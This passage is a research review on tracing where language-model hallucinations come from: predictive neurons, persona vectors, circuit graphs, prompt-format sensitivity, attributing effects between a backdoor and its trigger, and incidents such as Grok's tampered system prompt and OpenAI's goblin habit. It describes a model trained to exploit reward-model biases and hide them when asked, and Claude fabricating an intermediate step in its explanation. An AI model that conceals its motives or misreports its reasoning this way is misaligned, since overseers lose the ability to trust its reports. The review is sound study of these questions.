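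contribution = size of the neuron's output ÷ size of the whole layer's output

A classifier gave each neuron a weight and used the weighted contributions to predict whether an answer was false. Its training penalised the total size of the weights, which pushed most of them to zero. The researchers call the neurons left with positive weights H-Neurons. The table compares classifiers that used these neurons with classifiers that used the same number of randomly chosen ones. The last two columns show results for questions about invented things, such as a medicine that does not exist.

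| Model | H-Neurons per 100,000 | Trivia, H-Neurons | Trivia, random | Invented things, H-Neurons | Invented things, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 35 | 78.4% | 61.7% | 91.1% | 80.9% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1 | 81.0% | 61.1% | 86.6% | 57.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 10 | 76.9% | 62.0% | 71.9% | 56.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 18 | 83.6% | 65.2% | 95.9% | 58.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 70.1% | 56.1% | 43.1% | 50.6% |
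| Llama 3.3 70B | 1 | 82.7% | 68.4% | 96.7% | 69.6% |

A very small share of a model's neurons can therefore predict many of its false answers. Predictions from these H-Neurons are still wrong for between about one in six and three in ten trivia answers, and for Llama 3.1 8B they were less accurate than predictions from random neurons on questions about invented things. Random neurons also did better than chance on trivia for every model, so some information about hallucination must be spread well beyond the H-Neurons.

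The method does not show that these particular neurons are special. If two neurons nearly always rise and fall together, the classifier needs only one of them, and chance variation in the data can determine which one it keeps. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the work on two models with 4 billion parameters and found this problem. In three experiments on Gemma 3 4B, 19 of the 22 neurons the classifier selected were closely correlated with neurons it had not selected. When the researchers used a penalty that spreads weight across correlated neurons, at most a quarter of the original selection remained among the top-ranked neurons.

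Prediction still worked better than chance in the replication. The replication reports larger improvements over chance than the original on two of three sets of questions, but it compares the original's accuracy with a ranking score for its own results. On trivia with Gemma 3 4B, its classifier had a balanced accuracy of 71.2%, a little below the original 76.9%.

Whether the neurons work across subjects depends on which subjects are compared. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) trained classifiers on six kinds of task and tested each on the others. The average area under the curve was 78.3% within a task and 56.3% across tasks, where random guessing would give 50%. But Cavus and colleagues got 86.8% when they moved a classifier from trivia to biomedical questions.

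The tasks probably explain much of this difference. Trivia and biomedical questions both require a model to recall a fact. The six tasks also included judging whether a financial news item was positive, whether an action was moral and whether code had a security flaw. A mistake on one of these counts as a hallucination in the study, but it need not involve inventing a fact. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that hallucination has no universal signature in the neurons. Their results support this conclusion for errors in general but are weaker evidence about invented facts.

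### What happens when researchers change the neurons

If H-Neurons cause false answers, suppressing them should make false answers less common. Gao and colleagues multiplied the neurons' activity by factors from 0 to 3, but they mostly measured what they call over-compliance rather than how often models gave false answers. They tested whether models accepted false premises, followed misleading text in the prompt, abandoned correct answers when a user objected, or helped with harmful requests. All four behaviors generally became more common as the factor increased, although some models' results rose and fell along the way.

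One example question was based on the false premise that cats have feathers. A model that accepts this premise has to invent details about the feathers, so compliance can produce a hallucination. The researchers suggest that guessing the answer to a factual question is also a form of compliance, because the user expects an answer. This resembles Kalai and colleagues' argument that tests reward guessing, but the scaling experiment did not test whether grading had produced the neurons.

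Two later experiments measured factual answers directly. Vaddi and Vaddi switched off the neurons in three models, and the rate of wrong answers changed by only 0.19 percentage points, which could easily be chance. When Cavus and colleagues switched them off in Gemma 3 4B, its accuracy on trivia fell from 49.6% to 47.2%. They treat the fall as confirmation that the neurons affect behaviour, but someone trying to reduce errors would want accuracy to rise.

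The fall in accuracy may not mean that the model invented more answers. The replication counted refusals as incorrect, so a model that declined more questions instead of guessing would also lose accuracy. The two groups also chose their neurons differently. The replication used a fixed penalty, while Gao and colleagues set the penalty's strength partly by how well the model still answered trivia with the neurons suppressed, which favoured neurons that could be suppressed with little harm.

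These results show that H-Neurons are useful for predicting errors, but there is little evidence that switching them off makes a model more truthful. A neuron can predict an error without causing it, just as a car's fuel light can predict that the engine will stop.

### Whether the pattern begins in pretraining

To find out when the H-Neurons arose, Gao and colleagues took the classifiers they had trained on finished assistants and applied them to the base models. The classifiers still ranked false answers above true ones more often than chance for all six models, and did so over 86% of the time on trivia for the Mistral models.

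They also ranked all the neurons by how much post-training had changed their parameters, from 0 for the most changed to 1 for the least. A random group would average about 0.5. The H-Neurons averaged about 0.97 in Mistral Small and above 0.58 in the Gemma and Llama models, so post-training had changed them less than most neurons.

This is good evidence that a signal related to false answers exists before post-training, as the theorem by Kalai and colleagues suggests. It does not test the theorem, because the researchers did not vary how often facts appeared in the training data or compare base models trained in different ways. Post-training could still change how often a model guesses without changing these neurons, for example by adding a default refusal like the one in Claude.

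### Drift from one meaning to another

In *Distributional Semantics Tracing* (2025), Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues propose instead that a hallucinating model starts with a suitable interpretation of the prompt and drifts away from it in later layers. They studied four models with between 135 million and about 1 billion parameters. At each layer, they took the internal activity that would eventually determine the next word and checked which words it already matched best. They then replaced parts of the prompt to see which parts supported each of those words.

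In one test, the word "bank" appeared in a prompt about a river. At layer 15 of a small Qwen model, the activity matched words such as "river" and "water". By layers 23 and 27 it mostly matched "money" and "finance", and the model answered as if the bank were a financial one. The researchers track this change with a contextual alignment score:

score = match with words that fit the context ÷ match with all the selected words

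Suppose the match is 0.3 for "river", 0.2 for "water" and 0.1 for "money". The score is then (0.3 + 0.2)/0.6, or 0.83. If "river" later falls to 0.1 and "water" to 0, while "money" rises to 0.5, the score falls to 0.17. The researchers treat a score below 0.8 as a sign that the wrong meaning is taking over.

The score in the final layer had a correlation of −0.863 with the hallucination rate, so answers with low scores were much more likely to be wrong. Much of this correlation may be built into the measure, because the activity in the final layer directly determines the probability of each possible next word. If that activity matches "money" better than "river", the model is already likely to give the financial answer. A strong correlation several layers earlier would be better evidence that drift leads to errors.

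Bhatia and colleagues attribute the drift to words that often appear together in training data. One of their prompts described Elon Ganor, a technology entrepreneur and photo artist, but the model favoured Elon Musk, whose name probably appears far more often near "Elon" and "technology entrepreneur". Their experiments show that the model makes this association, but the researchers only inferred that it comes from the training data. They did not examine the data or train a model without those passages.

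This account need not conflict with the one for Claude. Most of the drift experiments tested whether a model used a clue in the prompt correctly, so the errors were mainly intrinsic hallucinations. The Karpathy error was extrinsic, because the prompt contained no information about his papers. The two accounts could also describe different stages of the same error. Recognising a name could stop a model from declining to answer, and a strong association could then determine which wrong answer it gives.

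### From training data to a direction inside the model

Persona vectors connect training data to internal activity more directly. In Anthropic's 2025 research on these vectors, a model answers the same questions under two opposite instructions, one that encourages it to invent facts and one that discourages it. The researchers average the model's internal activity over each set of answers and subtract one average from the other:

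v = average activity when inventing − average activity when not inventing

The result, v, is a direction in the model's activity. Adding v while the model writes makes invented answers more likely, and subtracting it makes them less likely.

Developers can use the same direction to check training data before they use it. They run the model on the answers in a dataset and on its own answers to the same questions, then compare the two along v:

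expected push = (average activity on the dataset's answers − average activity on the model's own answers) · v/‖v‖

If the dataset's answers averaged 4 along this direction and the model's own answers averaged 1, the difference would be 3, and training on the dataset would probably make the model invent answers more often. The Anthropic researchers found that this kind of measure helped predict which datasets would strengthen the tendency to invent answers.

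This could help explain why training on true but unfamiliar facts increased hallucination in earlier experiments. When a model confidently answers a question about a place it has never learned about, its internal activity might resemble what happens when it invents an answer, even if the answer is true. Researchers could test this idea with a persona vector.

The prediction is about how a dataset changes a model's general tendency to invent answers. It does not cover which false birthday the model will give, and a dataset could plant one false date without changing the average much. The vector also depends on the instructions used to create it, so it might partly represent obeying an instruction to make things up rather than guessing by mistake.

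Lindsey and colleagues studied a model in which researchers had planted a behaviour, which made it easier to link an internal feature to training. Part of the model's training text described a fictional study of biases in reward models, the programs that score answers during reinforcement learning. Further training taught the model to give answers that fit some of these biases, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. It answered "Chocolate" when asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup.

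The researchers found a feature that responded almost only to text about the fictional study or its biases. It was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, whatever the subject, but in only one of the same 100 texts without the conversation format. When they suppressed this feature and related ones, the answer about soup changed to vegetables.

The graph also showed that the bias features contributed only weakly to "Chocolate", while most of the contribution came from ordinary cooking features that training had apparently connected directly to the word. An investigator who found only the bias features would have missed most of the mechanism, even though the behaviour was planted and suppressing those features changed the answer. Without the training history, the investigator might also have struggled to tell whether the connection to chocolate was planted or was an odd habit learned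 from recipes.

### How much the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present successful examples, so the Karpathy case shows that the familiar-name mechanism can produce a hallucination, but not how often it does. Even if most hallucinations with clear graphs involved familiar names, those without clear graphs could have different causes.

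Even a successful graph leaves out much of the computation. The replacement model does not match Claude exactly, and the researchers add the difference back as error terms that they cannot interpret. They also copy Claude's attention patterns without explaining them. A graph can therefore show what the model did with a name it had attended to, but not why it attended to that name. Tests on Claude itself can confirm that a feature matters, but they cannot rule out other mechanisms that produce the same answer.

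Even a complete graph would show only how the finished model produced an answer, not why training made it work that way. In the Karpathy case, a graph can show links from his name to deep learning and then to a famous paper, but not which documents created those links. Researchers use influence functions to look for those documents, but nobody has yet combined the two methods to trace an ordinary hallucination from training documents through internal features to the false words.

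### Why the model's own explanation is weak evidence

If a user asked DeepSeek-V3 where it got 3 July, the model would generate its explanation the same way it generated the date, by predicting text. It has no list of the documents that changed its parameters, and if it named a web page, the page might not exist.

A model's explanation of its reasoning can be wrong too. In one case, Lindsey and colleagues traced Claude's calculations while it wrote out the solution to a problem for which it already had a target answer. Claude worked backwards from the target and made up an intermediate value that would lead to it. Someone reading the explanation would have thought Claude had used that value to find the answer.

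Training can also make a model not reveal the reason for its behaviour. The developers of the model that recommended chocolate penalised it for mentioning the reward-model biases, and it learned not to disclose them when asked. These are only two cases, and models' explanations may be accurate in others. An investigator has to check each explanation against other evidence, such as the model's internal activity or its answers when the prompt changes.

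## How prompt and model produce an answer together

Changing a prompt often changes the answer, so some people argue that nobody can blame a false answer on the model alone. The argument starts from how software generates a reply:

answer = f(θ, s, u, r)

θ stands for the model's parameters, s for the system prompt (the hidden instructions that a company places before a conversation), u for the user's prompt, and r for the random numbers used in sampling. A change to any of them can change the answer. When DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday, presumably only r differed. A company can also change s without telling users, as happened before an incident with xAI's chatbot Grok. According to one argument, if every answer comes from all four together, it makes no sense to blame a false or harmful answer on a backdoor or anything else hidden in the parameters.

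The model's own earlier words also affect what it writes next. Suppose a user asks whether Kalai was born in summer, and the model has no information but begins its reply with "Yes". If it then guesses evenly among the 92 days of summer, the probability of 3 July rises from 1/365 to 1/92. Zhang and colleagues (2023) described how errors can build on earlier errors in this way, which they called snowballing. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (Sun, Gai and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a false premise or a repeated wrong answer strengthens the model's association with further false statements. Snowballing explains how an error grows during a reply, but it is not a separate cause, because the model's earlier words also came from the parameters, the prompts and the random numbers.

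Every answer depends on all of these things, but some may contribute more than others, and it may still be possible to find out what the model contributed.

### How far a prompt can steer a model

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, measured how much a short prompt can control a model's output. They took passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia and chose a target token. A program then searched for up to ten tokens that, placed before the passage, would make the target the most probable next token.

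When the target was the token that actually came next in Wikipedia, the search succeeded at least 97% of the time for all three models tested, which had 7 or 40 billion parameters. For the 75 tokens that a model already ranked as most likely, it succeeded at least 85% of the time. For targets drawn evenly from the whole ranking, it succeeded only 46% of the time with Falcon-7b. Still, prompts of four tokens or fewer sometimes made one of the least likely tokens the most likely.

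A failed search does not prove that no suitable prompt exists, so these figures are minimums. The researchers also proved a limit for a single attention layer. Let Y be the layer's output at one position when it receives only the existing passage, and let Y⊥ be the part of Y at right angles to the desired output. No prompt of k tokens can produce the desired output if

‖Y⊥‖ > k × γ

The number γ depends on the layer's parameters, the passage, and how large the internal representations of the prompt's tokens can be. If Y⊥ had length 12 and γ were 1, no prompt of fewer than 12 tokens would work. The theorem shows that the parameters limit what a user can obtain from this layer, but it does not cover a whole model with many layers.

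Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, proved a more sweeping result. Modern language models are transformers, a type of neural network built around attention. Qiu and colleagues showed that there is a single transformer, Γ, that can compute anything a computer can compute, if it receives the right prompt. For every computable function φ there is a prompt π such that, for every input x,

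readout(Γ(π + x)) = φ(x)

The plus sign means that the input follows the prompt, and "readout" is a simple procedure that extracts the result from the steps the transformer writes out.

The proof constructs Γ explicitly. The prompt contains a program for a simple machine with two tapes of zeros and ones. Each instruction moves along a tape, writes a digit, stops the machine, or jumps to another instruction depending on the digit it finds. The transformer runs the program, writes down its steps, and uses them to work out the current state of the tapes. It can't have memorised the answers, because there are infinitely many computable functions and it has finitely many parameters.

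Qiu and colleagues designed these parameters by hand, without training. Their proof assumes exact arithmetic, a simplified form of attention that uses only the highest-scoring tokens, and as many written intermediate steps as the calculation needs. Nobody has shown that DeepSeek-V3 is such a transformer.

Even if a prompt could steer a model perfectly, these results would not show that the user caused every output. They concern what some prompt could make a model produce, but an investigator wants to know why the prompt somebody actually typed led to a false answer. Similarly, a spreadsheet program can carry out many different calculations, but a wrong total may still come from a bug in the program rather than the user's formula.

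The user asked for the day and month of Kalai's birthday, but nothing in the prompt favoured 3 July over 4 July. Choosing one of 365 equally likely dates takes about 8.5 bits of information (log₂ 365). The user did not supply that information, so it came from the parameters, any system prompt and the random numbers. The user would have supplied it if they had run a search like that of Bhargava and colleagues to find a string that forced the model to answer 3 July.

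### Small changes in formatting

People often vary a prompt's layout without thinking about it. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) compared formats that differed in details such as spacing, capital letters and the punctuation after a label. It tested ten random formats for each of 53 tasks. The median gap in accuracy between the best and worst format was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest reported gap was 76 points, for a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2.

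A prompt format that suited one model often did not suit another. When one of two Llama 2 models, with 13 billion and 70 billion parameters, beat the other by at least 2 points, a different format reversed the result by at least 2 points about 14% of the time. The effect of a format depends on which model receives it, which is good evidence that the prompt and the model produce an answer together.

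*A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found similar effects in newer models by changing only the character that separated the worked examples in a prompt. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, scores with the best and worst of 30 characters differed by 18.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 29.4 points for Gemma 2 9B. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 was no steadier than the smaller one. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), which reviews earlier research, also concludes that larger models remain sensitive to prompts.

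GPT-4o scored 78.6% with "@" between the examples and 33.0% with "?". Its average over all the characters was 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points. The score with "?" was therefore more than four standard deviations below average, and the scores for most characters were much closer together than those for "@" and "?" were.

A lower score doesn't always mean more false statements. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) analysed 140,000 outputs from four models and found that differences in accuracy depended strongly on whether the scoring program could read the answer. A right answer written in an unexpected form can lower a model's score. This scoring problem can't explain most of Sclar and colleagues' results, because they usually checked which of the permitted answers the model assigned the highest probability.

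*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, separated invented facts from other errors. Eliav used a program to generate an encyclopedia of 8,780 fictional solar systems, guilds and creatures, and presented the same facts as plain text, prose, tables or bulleted lists. With about 128,000 tokens of the encyclopedia in the prompt, the format changed one model's accuracy by as much as 48 percentage points. But when Eliav asked about facts that the text did not contain, the models never invented an answer in 5,760 attempts. As the text approached the maximum length a model could handle, the model refused to answer far more often.

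Zero out of 5,760 suggests a true rate below about 0.05% for questions of this kind. The questions were about a document in the prompt, so the result is little evidence about birthdays that a model must recall from training. But it shows that a model can be very sensitive to a prompt's format without making things up.

### Finding the words that lead to a false answer

ContextCite, a method from 2024, traces part of an answer to the documents and other text in a prompt. It repeatedly removes random sets of sentences, then fits a simple model that estimates how much each sentence contributed to a chosen statement. If removing one sentence from a retrieved article nearly always made "3 July" much less likely, that sentence would be a likely source of the date.

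Such a result applies to one context, and the same words may have a different effect in another. Sun and colleagues therefore looked for words that lead to the same hallucination in many contexts. They asked GPT-4o to summarise a scientific paper and gave only a web link, in which the paper's number began with 1410. GPT-4o instead described a different paper, "Adam: A Method for Stochastic Optimization", a famous work on training neural networks. Their method picked out fragments of the link, including "141", as the likely cause. When they put only those fragments after a sentence about a cat jumping over the moon, GPT-4o still named the Adam paper.

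They measure the association between a set of words in the prompt and a set of words in the answer as

association = ln[p(answer words | prompt words) ÷ p(answer words)]

The prompt words don't have to be adjacent. Suppose a model names Elton John in 2% of its replies overall, and in 10% of its replies to prompts that contain "Lion King". The association is ln(0.10/0.02), or 1.61. In one of the researchers' examples, OLMo completed a text about a successful singer born in New York and favoured Elton John, who was not born there. Adding that the singer had never watched *The Lion King* made this wrong answer more likely, presumably because Elton John wrote songs for the film.

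The method looks for the strongest association by creating 512 variations of the prompt, with random words replaced by similar ones. It starts with single tokens from the original prompt and repeatedly adds another, keeping the 20 best combinations at each step. The researchers then tested the chosen tokens in new prompts, whose other words were random or written by another model, and counted how often the false answer reappeared. The table shows the results when they kept half of the original prompt.

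| Type of question | Llama 70B, this method | Llama 70B, best other method | OLMo 7B, this method | OLMo 7B, best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software packages | 47.5% | 34.0% | 39.7% | 33.5% |
| Biographies | 29.0% | 4.9% | 17.3% | 1.0% |
| False premises | 18.7% | 6.1% | 57.6% | 28.1% |
| Prime factors | 70.4% | 39.3% | 29.4% | 25.3% |
| US senators | 42.9% | 11.1% | 30.1% | 13.7% |
| Numerical questions | 86.8% | 58.4% | 75.5% | 64.1% |
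| Scientific references | 30.1% | 14.7% | 48.4% | 27.4% |

The models would probably have repeated some of these false answers whichever words the researchers kept. On the numerical questions, every method that finished scored above 50% on both models, which suggests that the models often gave the same wrong number anyway. The biographies are stronger evidence because the other methods almost never reproduced those errors. The comparison also favours the new method, which looks for words that work across contexts, while most of the others rate the importance of words within one prompt.

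Sun and colleagues then searched OLMo's training data, about 400 million documents. For each set of prompt words they had found, they calculated how often documents containing those words also contained the false answer. This frequency correlated at 0.72 with how often the words reproduced the error in OLMo. The hallucinations therefore seem to reflect patterns in the training text. However, the researchers did not retrain the model without those documents, so they have not shown that the documents caused the errors.

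These results support the idea that prompt and model produce errors together. A link number can lead to the Adam paper only if the model's parameters associate the two, and that association has no effect until a prompt activates it. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) similarly describes hallucinations as cases where the prompt supports one answer and the model's learned associations favour another.

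### Dividing an effect between a backdoor and its trigger

A backdoor is an extreme case of joint production, because it has no effect without its trigger. Suppose that a poisoned model and a clean one each receive prompts with and without the trigger, and give false answers at these invented rates:

| | Prompt without trigger | Prompt with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 3% | 3% |
| Poisoned model | 3% | 98% |

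Neither the poison nor the trigger raises the 3% rate alone, but together they raise it by 95 percentage points, so the increase comes from their combination. If an investigator credited each cause with the increase that would disappear without it, the poison and the trigger would each get 95 points, which adds up to twice the actual increase.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint result, avoids this double counting. It adds the causes one at a time in every possible order and averages what each contributes. Whichever of the poison and the trigger comes first adds 0 points and the other adds 95, so each gets (0 + 95)/2, or 47.5 points. This is a reasonable way to share the effect, but the equal split comes from treating both orders alike and doesn't reveal a fact about the model. Any two causes that do nothing separately would also get equal shares.

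Biologists have faced the same problem with heredity and environment. In 1918, the statistician Ronald Fisher proposed assigning percentages of a trait's variation to its causes. According to *Genotype by environment interaction and breeding for robustness in livestock*, the biologist Lancelot Hogben later recognised a third source of variation, which arises when a particular heredity combines with a particular environment.

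In 1974, the geneticist Richard Lewontin argued that such percentages can't be general facts about causes. *Diversity and its causes* quotes his explanation that they depend on the "actual distribution of genotypes and environments" in the population studied. The backdoor example shows how large this effect can be. Let q be the share of models that are poisoned and t the share of prompts that contain the trigger, with the two unrelated. An analysis of how the rate of false answers varies would assign these shares:

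model's share = t(1 − q)/(1 − qt)

prompt's share = q(1 − t)/(1 − qt)

The rest is due to the combination. If half the models are poisoned and half the prompts contain the trigger, the model, the prompt and the combination each get a third. If half the models are still poisoned but 99% of the prompts contain the trigger, the model's share rises to 98%. If instead 99% of the models are poisoned and half the prompts contain the trigger, the model's share falls to 1%. The backdoor works the same way in all three cases, and the four rates in the table don't change.

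The size of a joint effect can also depend on how an investigator expects causes to combine. *Causal models in epidemiology* notes that two exposures may add to a person's risk or multiply it, and that researchers have found it difficult to tell which. Suppose a normal model gives 2% false answers with a clear prompt and 4% with a vague one, while a badly fine-tuned model gives 10% with the clear prompt and 20% with the vague one. Adding the separate effects predicts 12% (2 + 2 + 8) for the bad model with the vague prompt, so 8 points seem to come from the combination. Multiplying them predicts 20% (2 × 2 × 5), which leaves nothing to attribute to the combination. For the backdoor, both methods predict 3%, far below the observed 98%.

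### Changing the model or the prompt alone

Investigators can find out what a model contributed without percentages of this kind. They can keep the trigger in the prompt and replace the poisoned model with the clean one, which reduces false answers from 98% to 3%. They can also keep the poisoned model and remove the trigger, which has the same effect. Each comparison identifies a cause of the false answers under the conditions tested.

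Such comparisons can also help attribute single answers. When the poisoned model gives a false answer to a prompt with the trigger, the chance that the clean model would also have given one is at most 3/98, so at least 97% of these false answers depended on the poison. The same fraction depended on the trigger. The two fractions can add up to more than 100% because an answer can depend on both.

The same reasoning applies to ordinary hallucinations. OpenAI's o4-mini gave many more wrong answers than gpt-5-thinking-mini on the same SimpleQA questions. The questions can't explain that gap, but the comparison doesn't show which of the many differences between the models does. Sclar and colleagues instead kept the model fixed and varied the prompt format, so the gaps they found came from the prompts.

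The joint-production claim is therefore right that every answer depends on both the prompt and the model, and that there is no single correct percentage for each. But a false answer can still be due to something hidden in the model, and the claim is wrong if it means otherwise. A user who types "DD-MM" without knowing it is a trigger helps cause the false date only in the sense that someone who turns on a light helps cause a fire in faulty wiring.

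An outsider usually can't make the full comparison. Running DeepSeek-V3 with and without a suspected trigger fills in only the bottom row of the backdoor table. The top row requires a model trained the same way but without the suspected data, and nobody outside the company has one. Without that model, even a large difference in the bottom row would not show that the suspected data caused it, because a clean model might also react to the string, much as GPT-4o's score fell when a question mark separated its examples.

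With a closed service, even the bottom row is uncertain. Su and colleagues point out that services such as OpenAI's may process a prompt in undisclosed ways and send requests to different models. A user who sends two prompts that differ by one word can't be sure that both went to the same model with the same hidden instructions.

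## Reports from deployed systems

Users of a closed chatbot see only its replies, while the company that runs it can check the hidden instructions, training data and reward scores behind them. When a strange output attracts public attention, the explanation therefore often comes from the company, and outsiders must work out how much of it they can confirm.

### Grok's remarks about South Africa

For a few hours on 14 May 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, brought up the conspiracy theory of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about other subjects. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes how a baseball podcast asked Grok for the statistics of the Orioles shortstop Gunnar Henderson. Grok answered the question, then wrote at length about attacks on white farmers.

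xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, telling it to give a specific response on a political topic. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), the company said the change had bypassed its review process.

Grok posts its replies publicly, so outsiders could see when the remarks started and stopped, and that they did not depend on the question. This pattern fits a changed system prompt, because that hidden text comes before every conversation and a company can change it back in minutes. False pages in the training data would not explain why the remarks began suddenly, appeared in replies about baseball and ended the same day. But the replies might have looked the same if xAI had briefly switched to a different model or changed other software that adds text to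 prompts.

*xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* notes that xAI did not disclose who made the change or how. Grok's replies to users included the claim that its prompt instructed it to accept the "white genocide" story as real. Such a claim is somewhat better evidence than a model's account of its training, because the system prompt is part of the model's input and the model can sometimes repeat it. But the model can also generate a made-up instruction that fits what users already suspect.

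xAI then promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, as IT-Online reported. Outsiders can read the published prompts, but they can't confirm that the live service uses them, and later versions don't show what the prompt contained on 14 May. They could give the alleged instruction to a Grok model and see whether it started talking about South Africa in replies about baseball. That would show that such an instruction could produce the remarks, but not that xAI's system had contained it.

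A changed prompt is still very likely the cause. The claim that the change was unauthorised depends on xAI's word. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that the company had given a similar explanation for an incident in February. It also reports that Grok questioned the historical consensus on the Holocaust death toll, and that xAI had not clarified whether the May change also caused this.

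### OpenAI's models and goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. The investigation shows how a developer can trace an unplanned behaviour to a stage of training, although these metaphors are not hallucinations.

After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's replies, and "gremlin" 52% more common. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and many of the mentions came from users who had chosen a personality called "Nerdy". These users received 2.5% of all replies, but their replies contained 66.7% of the goblins. The ratio of mentions per reply, with and without the Nerdy setting, was

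(66.7/2.5) ÷ (33.3/97.5) ≈ 78

The system prompt for the Nerdy personality asked for playful language, which could explain some of the difference. To find out whether training had added to it, OpenAI compared answers the model had written to the same tasks during reinforcement learning. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, the reward for this personality tended to give higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than to answers without them. OpenAI had not intended the reward to favor these words.

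Training applied this reward only with the Nerdy prompt, but mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI's explanation is that the habit spread to other conversations, and that reusing the model's own answers as fine-tuning examples reinforced it. The company found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, which never had a Nerdy setting but mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did.

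OpenAI doesn't report training a second model without the reward, which would have been the most direct test. Mentions fell when OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March, but that also removed the prompt asking for playful language, so the drop doesn't isolate the reward's effect. Something else in training could have raised the use of these words both with and without the prompt. Even so, the reward gave higher scores to outputs with these particular words, which is specific evidence for OpenAI's explanation, and that explanation is probably right.

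Outsiders could see the habit and one of the attempts to stop it. The day before OpenAI published its explanation, Willison (2026) quoted the instructions for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, which told GPT-5.5 never to talk about goblins, raccoons, pigeons and other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The instructions showed that OpenAI knew about the habit, but they did not explain its cause. The model had learned the habit from how its answers were scored, so searching the web for pages about goblins would not have revealed the cause, and only OpenAI had the reward scores.

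### A phrase from a faulty scan

Outsiders have had some success tracing errors that are unusual enough to recognise. "Vegetative electron microscopy" sounds like a laboratory technique but means nothing. According to Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds*, a Russian chemist noticed it in a journal article and commented on it online in November 2022. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who looks for scientific fraud, then suggested it might have come from a 1959 article printed in two columns, where "vegetative" in the left column is directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the right. Software that read straight across the page would join them. Magazinov speculated that a language model had learned the phrase from such a scan.

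Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025) tested this idea in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*. They found the scanning error in two articles from the 1950s. Another likely origin is a mistranslation of "scanning electron microscopy", a real technique, because the Farsi words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot. Two Iranian papers used the phrase in English in 2017 and 2019, before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020.

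The researchers gave several models passages from the 1950s articles to continue. GPT-3 consistently produced the nonsense phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", while two older models, GPT-2 and BERT, did not. For a later OpenAI model, GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, the 17 most likely continuations were all this phrase. The error also persisted in GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5.

Snoswell and colleagues compared what was known about the models' training data and identified Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages, as the most likely source. Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real* reports that they could do this only because OpenAI had named Common Crawl in its paper on GPT-3.

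It is fairly certain that GPT-3 learned the phrase from text containing the error, because a model is very unlikely to invent those three words at that point in the article. The evidence that this text came from Common Crawl is weaker. GPT-3 has about a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2, so it might have memorised a rare phrase that a smaller model would not have learned from the same text. Snoswell and colleagues inferred the source from descriptions of the datasets, not from a copy of the faulty scan in GPT-3's training text. If OpenAI had released that text, a tool such as OLMoTrace could have searched it for the phrase. Newer models may have learned the phrase from other sources, such as the papers that used it or news stories about them.

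It is less clear whether language models put the phrase into scientific papers. By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing it, and the phrase had become more frequent since 2020. Some authors may have used a language model, but others may have mistranslated the Farsi term or copied the phrase from an earlier paper. Most of the papers Magazinov's search found had authors from Iran, which is also consistent with a translation error. When the phrase appeared in one of its journals, the publisher Elsevier at first defended it as shorthand for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", but later issued a correction.

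### Learned in training or found by search

As with the April Fool's story about bees, a chatbot's false statement may come from a page found by search rather than from training. Freethink's article says that Google's AI once encouraged people to put glue on pizza, and that 404 Media traced the advice to a Reddit post. The article cites this as an example of how training data can lead to odd outputs, but the post could also have reached the model through search, and identifying the post does not show which route it took.

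The same question arises with the Pravda network, a group of websites that publish pro-Russian propaganda. In 2025, critics claimed that the network was corrupting chatbots by filling the web with false stories. A study in the Harvard Misinformation Review instead attributed most chatbot answers that repeated such stories to missing information. When reliable outlets have published little about a subject, a search may find hardly anything except propaganda.

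An investigator could test these explanations by asking the same questions with search turned on and off. If a false story mostly disappeared without search, search would probably be responsible, even if the chatbot did not cite a propaganda page. If the story appeared just as often without search, the model would probably have learned it in training, though possibly from another site.

The subjects of the questions would also help distinguish these explanations. If missing information is the main cause, the chatbot should repeat propaganda mostly about events that few reliable outlets have covered, whereas false stories should also appear in answers about well-covered events if the network has changed what the model learned more generally. Experiments with planted documents show that a small amount of text can change a model's behaviour, but they don't show that this network has done so.

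The two explanations are also partly compatible. The network planted its false stories on the web, and missing information would help explain why a search engine returned those pages and why the model had no better sources. Neither would mean that anyone had altered the model's parameters.

### Software packages that nobody planted

Programmers often build software from packages of ready-made code, which they download by name from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Language models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, had 16 models write 576,000 code samples. The models named 2.23 million packages, and 19.7% of those names were not in the registries.

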